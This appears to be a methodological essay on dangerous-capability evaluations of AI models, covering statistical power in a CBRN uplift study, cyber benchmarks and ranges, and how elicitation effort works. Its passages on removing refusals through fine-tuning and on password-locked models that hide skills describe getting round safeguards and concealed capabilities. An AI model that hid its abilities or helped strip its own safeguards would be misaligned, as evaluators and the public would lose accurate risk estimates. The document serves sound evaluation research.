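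Dropping the Bonferroni correction could add gains but not remove any, so the radiological verdict would again stay the same. Another domain might get the same verdict, depending on the uncorrected p-values, which the written results don't include. The grading scheme has up to 29 measures for a chemical or biological plan. If the researchers corrected for 29 tests, each result had to be significant at about the 0.17% level instead of 5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that researchers should expect chance findings when a study has many outcomes and no such correction. With 29 independent measures, a useless model would show at least one falsely significant gain in newly created plans about 52% of the time (1 − 0.975^29).

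However, the researchers already guarded against flukes by requiring a gain to appear on the same measure in both comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, that rule alone would cut the 52% to about 2%. The real figure would be higher, since both comparisons use the crossover group's first-day plans and the extra session may have improved the second-day plans. Requiring a gain in both comparisons and a Bonferroni correction is therefore very strict, but dropping both rules would make false alarms common.

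The published figures show that if the 10% line for expert-level instruction were raised to 20%, biological weapons would no longer meet the criterion, and at 30% nuclear weapons wouldn't either. Neither change would affect the overall verdicts, because both domains already fail other criteria. At 70%, no domain would meet the criterion, and the radiological domain would drop below the overall threshold. The experts and researchers settled on 10% through discussion and didn't calculate harm, so there is no such calculation to show whether 20% would be worse. The biological score is also uncertain. If the experts rated about 94 items, one for each model-assisted plan, a 95% interval would run from roughly 12% to 28%, which includes 20%.

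### The smallest effect the study could detect

A verdict of "no material uplift" is informative only if the study could have found such uplift. The minimum detectable effect, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it, is the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. For a comparison of two groups' average scores, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detection, it is approximately

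(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. In the chemical domain, 45 people created plans with the model and 92 without it, which gives 0.51. The result is 0.50 for the biological domain, 0.51 for the nuclear one and 0.56 for the radiological one, which had the smallest treatment group. With a difference of half a standard deviation, a randomly chosen person with the model would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time.

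These figures are for a single test, and a Bonferroni correction for all the measures in a domain would raise them to between 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers used tests that compare ranks rather than averages, but this makes little difference for scores with a roughly normal distribution.

Suppose the chemical scores have a standard deviation of two points on the 0-to-10 scale. Without the correction for 29 tests, an observed gain in newly created plans would be significant at 0.7 points, so the 10% rule's one-point minimum would decide the verdict. With it, the gain would have to reach about 1.1 points. If the model's true benefit were exactly one point, the study would detect it only about 35% of the time, and less often if the gain also had to appear in the revised plans. The biological and nuclear groups were about the same size, so a finding of "no material uplift" in those domains doesn't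 rule out a benefit of the size the researchers call material.

Low power also affects the positive result. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes, small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only unusually large results reach significance. The radiological uplift may therefore be real but smaller than measured.

### After the model crossed the line

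Amazon responded to the radiological finding by adding training data aimed at the areas where the model had helped and by updating its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model fell below the thresholds when retested with the same criteria. They don't give the scores or group sizes for that retest, so it is hard to tell how much the safeguards achieved. If the true uplift was close to the threshold, even an unchanged model would have fallen below it in about half of repeat tests. A lower result may also mean that the model had learned to refuse but still had the knowledge.

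The researchers acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the likelihoods are experts' projections. They expect the scoring guidelines and cut-offs to need recalibrating as models improve, and suggest that AI systems could do some of the first grading to reduce the cost. Recalibration would make it harder to compare verdicts over time. Keeping numbered versions of the tests may help. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, list this among the solutions emerging from interviews with 16 practitioners.

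Romero-Severson and colleagues, who prefer detailed description to significance tests, argue that nobody currently needs uplift studies for a "go/no-go" decision. But Amazon's senior leaders make what the company calls a "go/no-go" decision before a release, so Amazon needs some rule for reaching a verdict.

Amazon also tested its own model. Seven of the paper's eleven authors work or used to work there, and the other four are from Nemesys Insights, the contractor that helped to run the study. Under Amazon's framework, the evaluation team reports a crossed threshold to a group that includes the head of the team developing the model. Blind grading limits a developer's influence on the scores, and Amazon published an unfavourable radiological result, which is evidence against the suspicion that it designed the study to clear its model. Blinding doesn't stop a developer from influencing the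 choice of criteria, though. The researchers say they fixed their criteria before collecting the data, but they don't point to a public record made at the time, such as the preregistration for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

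## Choosing a test of cyber capability

Most cyber tests need no human participants. The model attacks a computer system by itself and a program checks whether it reached the goal, so evaluators can test a new model in days rather than months. These tests suit thresholds like OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns attacks with little or no human guidance, but they don't measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a human attacker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest simulated attack. AISI did not measure uplift in that test, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

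Evaluators can choose capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges or tests on real software. They can also convert a model's scores on a set of tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a chosen success rate.

| Measure | What the model does | What success shows about an attacker | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Solves one self-contained puzzle | The model can supply that skill | Whether it can combine skills |
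| Cyber range | Carries out an attack of many steps on a simulated network | The model can run a whole attack on a network with similar weaknesses | Whether it would beat defenders who respond |
| Real software | Finds or exploits flaws in products that people use | An attacker could use the same flaw against that product | Whether the flaw is enough to get into an organisation |
| Time horizon | Attempts tasks that take people minutes or hours | How long a task an attacker could hand over | Whether real attacks resemble the tasks |

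### Single skills

AISI has a suite of 96 short tasks that test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each expert task therefore accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

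Models have moved up these levels quickly. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that success on apprentice tasks rose from under 10% to about half in the two years to December 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks.

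An attacker needs more skills than these puzzles test. Each puzzle is guaranteed to have a solution, and there is no penalty for activity that a defender would detect. Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI said in a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that the institute moved towards ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

Some tests cover an even smaller part of an attack. One is ExploitBench, which British and American government evaluators used in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model receives a known flaw and has to build a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. ExploitBench doesn't test whether the model could have found the flaw itself. OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that both finds and exploits flaws, so a high ExploitBench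 score alone can't show that a model has reached it.

The kind of test can also change which model looks more dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's range slightly less often, but the difference could easily be chance. GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on its ranges. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many short tasks.

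### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has standard hacking tools and works in a simple scaffold, which condenses the record of its earlier work when that record grows too long.

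*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Because the budget was the same for each model, the rise reflects better models rather than longer attempts.

Measuring progress by steps completed makes it look greater than measuring it by the hours of expert work those steps represent. The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack (43%). If a developer set its cut-off at "half the attack", this run would exceed it when measured in steps but not in hours.

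Neither percentage measures harm. A model that stops at step 22 hasn't stolen the data, although a skilled person might be able to take over from there.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI gave both models up to 100 million tokens, so these averages aren't comparable with the 9.8. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

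Failures on a cyber range are hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from a result like this whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. An attacker could make up for a missing skill by supplying one tool, but might find it harder to make up for poor planning.

A range's name can be misleading too. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later version of the same model finished the range.

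### Real software

AISI planted weaknesses in "The Last Ones", so success shows only that a model can find weaknesses of that kind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model gets a goal that a program can check, such as running its own code on a database server, and must find a way to reach it. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

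Astra's successes included zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. One was in the latest release of a widely used database system, and it let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over a network run commands on that server. Such a flaw is much stronger evidence of real danger than a solved puzzle because it exists outside the test.

Even so, Irregular made some targets easier to attack than they would be in normal use. Astra broke into the part of a common browser that runs website code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which confines that code. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

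The difficulty labels are also unreliable. Irregular grades its challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so a threshold that required success on Hard challenges would be less demanding than it sounds. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, Elite.

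Tests on real software are hard to repeat because the software changes. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies concerned, and once they fix them, the next model will face a harder test. To make a fair comparison, Irregular ran both models on the same snapshot of the challenges. A developer that reruns the test a year later can keep scores comparable by using the old snapshot, but some of its flaws may have become public by then. Current software would make the test more relevant, but the scores would not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

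Tests on a working organisation's systems are rarer. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The platform's own engineers worked with the models, so the exercise is better evidence of how models can help defenders than of what an outsider could achieve. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on using AI in cyber defence, also cautions that high benchmark scores don't necessarily mean good performance on real systems.

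### Half the time or four times in five

To calculate a time horizon, AISI first estimates how long each short task takes a security expert. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the suite.

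Estimates of how long an attack would take a human are uncertain. AISI's paper on "The Last Ones" gives 14 hours for the whole attack, while its later posts give about 20. If a threshold were set in hours of human work, a change like that could move a model across it.

The reliability level has a larger effect. One common curve for the success rate on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

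where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/β). When β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. When β is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth. On this curve, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at 80% could correspond to about one hour at 50% or to more than four.

The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the reliability level chosen. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.5, while model B has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1. At 80% reliability, A's horizon falls to 30 minutes and B's to one hour, so B ranks higher. Both models succeed on 67% of two-hour tasks, so both would meet a threshold of "can do two-hour tasks" if it required 50% reliability, but neither would if it required 80%.

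Irregular's results show the same effect on real data. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten long attack scenarios, but its average success rate across the ten was 59%. With that average, it can't have reached 80% reliability in more than seven of them. A developer could therefore report nine out of ten or at most seven from the same runs, depending on whether it required one success or 80% reliability.

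The success rate a test should require depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. Someone searching for flaws in their own copy of a program can fail in private as many times as their resources allow, so even a 50% success rate is too strict a requirement for that attacker. An intruder inside a monitored network may get only one try, because a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

Long attacks also require high reliability at each step. If a model had one chance at each of 32 steps, it would need a success rate of about 98% per step to finish half its runs. On a range without defenders, models can usually retry failed steps, so they can finish with much lower reliability than they would need on a monitored network.

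AISI's November 2025 estimate of the growth rate was the same at 50% and 80%, so the choice between them matters less for following a trend than for deciding whether a model has reached a fixed threshold.

### When a test stops separating models

The longest task in AISI's short-task suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

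A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level, so evaluators can't locate it if the model hardly ever fails. AISI says time horizons become impossible to calculate without the token limit. It keeps the limit partly for this reason and accepts that the results understate what models can do. Even with the limit, the upper ends of the estimates for the two models are very uncertain.

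A perfect score on six long tasks is also weak evidence that a model is 80% reliable on tasks of that length. If the six were a random sample, a model that could solve only 61% of long tasks would still get all six right about one time in 20.

A test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold even if the model reaches the test's ceiling. If the threshold is set at four-hour tasks, a model that solves nearly everything up to 12 hours has crossed it. But comparisons with earlier models become less reliable, because two models with perfect scores may differ greatly.

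AISI responded by building harder ranges. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

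Zero Energy therefore went from too hard to too easy between one generation of models and the next. Both Astras have a perfect score on it and differ only in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Those differences matter to an attacker, but a pass-or-fail threshold would not reflect them.

The same two models can look nearly identical or completely different depending on the test:

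| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% | 1 |
| Irregular, short tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Irregular, short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 15 |
| Irregular, real software and hardware | 15% | 38% | 23 |
| Irregular, long scenarios | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| AISI, Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% | 100 |

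The six-point difference on network attacks is small because GPT-5.6 Sol already scored close to the maximum. A developer that relied on those tasks could have judged the models similar. Zero Energy exaggerates the difference between models, since a model that completed most of the task would still score zero. Partial credit, as in "The Last Ones", avoids this problem but again requires deciding how much each step is worth.

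The two evaluators also describe Astra's limits differently. Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at the Critical level. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The results needn't conflict, because a network that follows good practice may still be easier to attack than a fully hardened product. But OpenAI's threshold refers to well-protected systems, which could reasonably mean either kind of target.

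### The missing defenders

"The Last Ones" has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded from this test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside. In spring 2026, the institute said it was adding active defences to its tests.

It has done so only in part. Zero Energy has separate administrator workstations, protected internal traffic and endpoint protection, which is software that monitors each machine for malicious activity and responds automatically. But no person or AI system investigates alerts, isolates machines or removes the intruder.

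GPT-6.2 Astra did hardly any better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tasks on avoiding detection, even though it improved sharply elsewhere. If stealth is improving more slowly than other skills, success on unmonitored ranges will rise faster than success against companies with a good security team. However, these tasks are short and come from one evaluator. An attacker who is fast enough also may not need to hide. Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to finish overnight when nobody is on duty.

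AISI also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and used software updates from before September 2026. Both choices made the attack easier. But the network had no employees to trick, forgotten old machines or cloud accounts, all of which give real attackers more ways in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, said the range may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the centre, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. He also says the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

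AISI meant the models to start outside the network and break into its public-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach the internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can already reach the internal systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the next version will test an outside start and an inside start separately.

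Realism also conflicts with containment. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations because of failures in test isolation in July 2026. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models couldn't download tools or look up recently published flaws as a criminal would. This is one reason to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", as AISI describes it in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

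Adding human defenders would make a range more realistic but its results less stable. The same model might succeed against a tired team and fail against a better one. Automated defenders would behave more consistently, but a developer could train a model to get around their rules. Evaluators who add either kind could measure the defence separately, for example by recording how often it stops a standard set of human-designed attacks and how long it takes. Other teams could then tell whether a different result came from the model or from the defenders.

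## Setting elicitation effort: prompts, tools, fine-tuning and safeguards

A test result also depends on how well the evaluators prepare the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave an early estimate of this effect. It reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If giving a model a web browser raises its score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the browser has a "compute-equivalent gain" of five.

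Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at about $50 million, so for that model these limits are $500,000 and $5,000. Far more people can therefore afford to improve a model than to train one.

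The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues derived them from other papers' results and ran no experiments of their own. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to others. Davidson and colleagues still suggested that developers apply safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level, to leave room for later improvements. Anthropic's first policy had such a buffer, set at sixfold. A single technique with a more than sixfold gain could use up the whole buffer on the tasks it helps with.

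### Six choices besides compute

| Choice | Options | How it can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A plain request, or advice on how to plan and reason | Steers the model towards a good method, or away from one |
| Worked examples | None, or one or more solved problems | Show what a good answer looks like, but may suggest the wrong approach |
| Tools | None, or a browser, a command line and so on | Let the model look things up, run code and check its work |
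| Scaffold | A simple loop, or software that manages memory and divides up the work | Keeps a long task on track |
| Fine-tuning | None, or further training on related tasks | Makes rare good answers common, and may add knowledge |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters on or off | Refusals hide what the model knows |

More elaborate prompts don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint exercise in which several countries' AI institutes ran two unnamed models on capture-the-flag tasks. On the easier of two task sets, Model E solved 67.5% of tasks with a plain prompt, 62.0% when told to reason step by step, and 62.8% when also given a worked example. Model F solved 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8% with the same three prompts. If the cut-off had been 65%, Model E would have crossed it only with the plain prompt.

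Scores varied by around five points between repeated runs in the least consistent settings, so a single run of each prompt could have ranked the prompts differently. In the 2023 review, by contrast, step-by-step prompting improved results on many benchmarks as much as using more than nine times the training compute would have. Newer models often reason step by step without being told to, which may be why the instruction no longer helped.

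Revising prompts in response to a model's mistakes is more promising. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open model 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and rewrote its own instructions. It solved more puzzles this way than by retrying with the same prompt. The best method raised the share of puzzles solved from 58% in a single attempt to over 81%, for less than $36 of computing. Part of that gain comes from having several attempts, which an intruder on a monitored network might not get.

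For the case where an attacker gets only one attempt, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model beforehand on 33 of its own successful attempts. It then did better on puzzles it hadn't seen. Training for twice as long made its solutions less varied, which reduced the benefit of trying again.

Removing a tool may have little effect if the model can find a substitute. In the joint exercise, evaluators took away either the command-line tool or the Python tool, and scores fell only slightly. Both programs were still installed, so the models often ran one from inside the other. Model E adapted less well to losing the command line. Scores would probably have fallen further if the evaluators had uninstalled the programs.

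Broken tools can make a model look weaker than it is. An automated review of the exercise's records found failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few of the easy ones. Some tasks may have been hard only because the test environment lacked something they needed, or the models may have tried the internet only when they were already stuck. Evaluators could test these explanations by restoring the connection and running the hard tasks again.

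The records also show models getting stuck in loops. Model E made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, compared with 12.4% for Model F. If a simple warning from the scaffold breaks the loop and the model then succeeds, the original failure was weak evidence of its hacking skill.

The best recent measurements of how scaffolds affect scores come from ordinary programming tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of a set of coding tasks with one scaffold and 38.8% with another. More complex scaffolds were not reliably better. For recent Claude and Gemini models, the developers' own scores were 2 to 4 points above the best results with open-source scaffolds. An outside evaluator who uses a public scaffold may therefore get a lower score than the developer would.

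*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effects of a scaffold's parts separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools added 3.3, and software between the model and its tools added 2.2. Changing the general instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3 points. The same parts probably matter in both cyberattacks and programming, because both involve long sequences of commands, but the effects may differ in size.

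These results don't give evaluators a procedure to follow. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* acknowledges that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute has its researchers follow a checklist, which includes running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures and reporting techniques that didn't work. Reporting these techniques helps outsiders tell whether a team tried a technique without success or never tried it.

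In the joint exercise, the choice between the two sets of puzzles affected success more than any setting did. But the exercise tested only inexpensive changes and didn't include fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

OpenAI tested more expensive changes to gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and at least $1 million worth of computing. This attacker could train an existing model further but could not train one like gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

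The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and private collections. They also trained it to find errors that another model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cyber, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag tasks and kept a harder, professional set for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions, because a model with a browser can raise its score by copying answers.

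Fine-tuning made a large difference on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though its training targeted that task. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

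Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The specialised biology training, which needed far more expertise to prepare, contributed less. An attacker could therefore get much of the benefit without assembling similar expert data.

The cyber results hardly changed. The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of five small cyber ranges without hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either. 74% of the time, the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four points.

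Wei and colleagues, by contrast, got a large improvement in cyber capability for less than $36, but they used an older model, easier puzzles and repeated attempts. OpenAI started with a model that it had already trained extensively to use tools and solve problems. The elicitation gap may be small if the developer has already done much of the work that an attacker would do.

"Worst case" is still too strong a description of the cyber result. Most failures involved general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon, and a better scaffold might have prevented some of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that other researchers got better results by dividing work among several agents. Their training data also included no real-world zero-days.

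The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after fine-tuning. Their argument depends on the earlier judgment of o3, so a mistake in that judgment would affect the conclusions about both models.

### Refusals and filters

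A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, so the relevant score for gpt-oss is the one above 20%. The score of zero reflects what an ordinary user gets by asking.

Evaluators of a closed model can test a version that the developer has trained not to refuse. Wallace and colleagues used such a version of o3 to estimate the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Filters that run outside the model need a separate test, because they block some conversations even when the model would answer. A developer can then report what the model can do and how much of that gets past the safeguards.

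### How much effort is enough

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. The EU's Code of Practice sets a similar standard, requiring signatories' methods to match the abilities of potential attackers and be at least state of the art, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These two requirements conflict when a threshold is about novices, since few novices can use state-of-the-art methods.

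Matching elicitation effort to the attacker's resources keeps the test relevant to the threat, but evaluators have to guess who the attacker is. AI Security Institute researchers note that malicious actors vary widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. Stelling and colleagues scored one framework that takes this approach 75%, a fairly high mark. They still wanted the developer to state in it what resources it expects attackers to have and how much computing it uses for fine-tuning.

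An attacker can also rely on other people's elicitation work. People have published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, and a novice can download one. The evaluators' effort should then match that of the most skilled person likely to share their work, even if the threshold concerns novices.

A more cautious approach is for evaluators to put in more effort than the likely attacker would. Testing usually lasts weeks, while attackers may have years, so some extra effort compensates for the evaluators' shorter time. Shah and colleagues think that going beyond the likely attacker is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It can also produce false alarms, if a model crosses the threshold only after training that no plausible attacker would carry out. But they favour giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how a model's safeguards work, when the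 aim is to break those safeguards.

Evaluators can also keep increasing elicitation effort until the score stops improving. Wei and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for the number of attempts and steps per attempt, and want evaluators to show that the score has levelled off. This rule requires no guess about the attacker, and outsiders can check it if evaluators publish intermediate scores.

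A score can level off because one method has stopped helping, even though another would raise it further. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, retrying the same prompt brought diminishing gains, while rewriting the prompt solved more puzzles. Wallace and colleagues found that having several copies of the model vote on biology questions did not help, but this is little evidence of what a better tool would do. Shah and colleagues point out that there is always some way to improve a model's score, so there is no clear place to stop. They call the right amount of effort an open question.

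A model's distance from the cut-off also matters when deciding whether to stop elicitation. In a hypothetical test with a cut-off of 60%, one model scores 52% with its refusals removed, 56% with better tools and 57% after fine-tuning. A second model scores 20%, 27% and 35% after the same steps. The first model's gains have nearly stopped, but an improvement as large as the 5.6 points that memory added in the coding experiment would take it past the cut-off. The second model is far below the cut-off, but its gains are still growing. A rule based only on whether gains have stopped would let evaluators finish with the first model, even though it is closer to the cut-off.

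A workable rule could combine parts of all three approaches. The evaluators would write down what access, skills and money the attacker has, try every method within those limits until the results stop improving, and add a margin for methods they missed. They could stop early if the model crossed the cut-off. Choosing the size of the margin would still require judgment, but readers could see how much the verdict depended on it.

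### Closed models and published weights

People who use a closed model through the developer's service can change their prompts and build their own scaffolds. They can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that service, and the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Testing a closed model with as much effort as current attackers use may therefore be enough, provided the developer retests it as methods improve and nobody steals the weights. Someone who stole them could remove the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters.

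Publishing the weights gives everyone those options permanently. OpenAI notes in the gpt-oss model card that testing for such a release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. The developer also has to allow for techniques that don't exist yet. Testers therefore have a much stronger reason to exceed the capabilities of today's attackers when they assess open-weight models, and they should do so by a wider margin.

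Developers of open models also ask how much a release adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned. This probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add, because attackers could fine-tune the rivals too. The error was on the cautious side for this release, but a developer that tested its own model lightly and its rivals' thoroughly could make a dangerous release look harmless. Wallace and colleagues also warn that small additions can accumulate over a series of open releases.

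### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Enough training can teach a model something it could not do before. In that case, a higher score doesn't show that the earlier test missed an ability. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose that training elicits an ability if it makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce within a practical budget, and creates one if it brings new answers within that budget.

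Their mathematics shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that training rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y and R(y) is its reward, the best possible result of training gives that answer a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and let β be 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the model was originally right once in 1,000 attempts, it is now right about 96% of the time. If it was originally right once in a billion attempts, it is now right about once in 45,000. The same training makes the first ability reliable and leaves the second practically out of reach. In practice the second case would be even worse, because the model would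 almost never produce a correct answer for the training to reward.

Whether training provides a new ability or only saves time depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Before any training, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one correct answer from the first model, compared with 1% for an attacker who can make only ten. The same training could therefore only save time for the attacker with 1,000 attempts, while giving the attacker with ten an ability that was practically unavailable before.

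Researchers can most easily be sure that training has elicited an ability when they have hidden the ability themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the skills without the password. Rewarding correct answers often worked too, but less reliably.

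OpenAI's biology experiment is harder to classify. Removing refusals drew out knowledge that the model already had, the browser brought in outside information, and the training on faulty protocols may have taught new skills. Wallace and colleagues allowed outside help because a real attacker would use it, while Wei and colleagues excluded it because it would have made it harder to tell how much of the danger came from the model.

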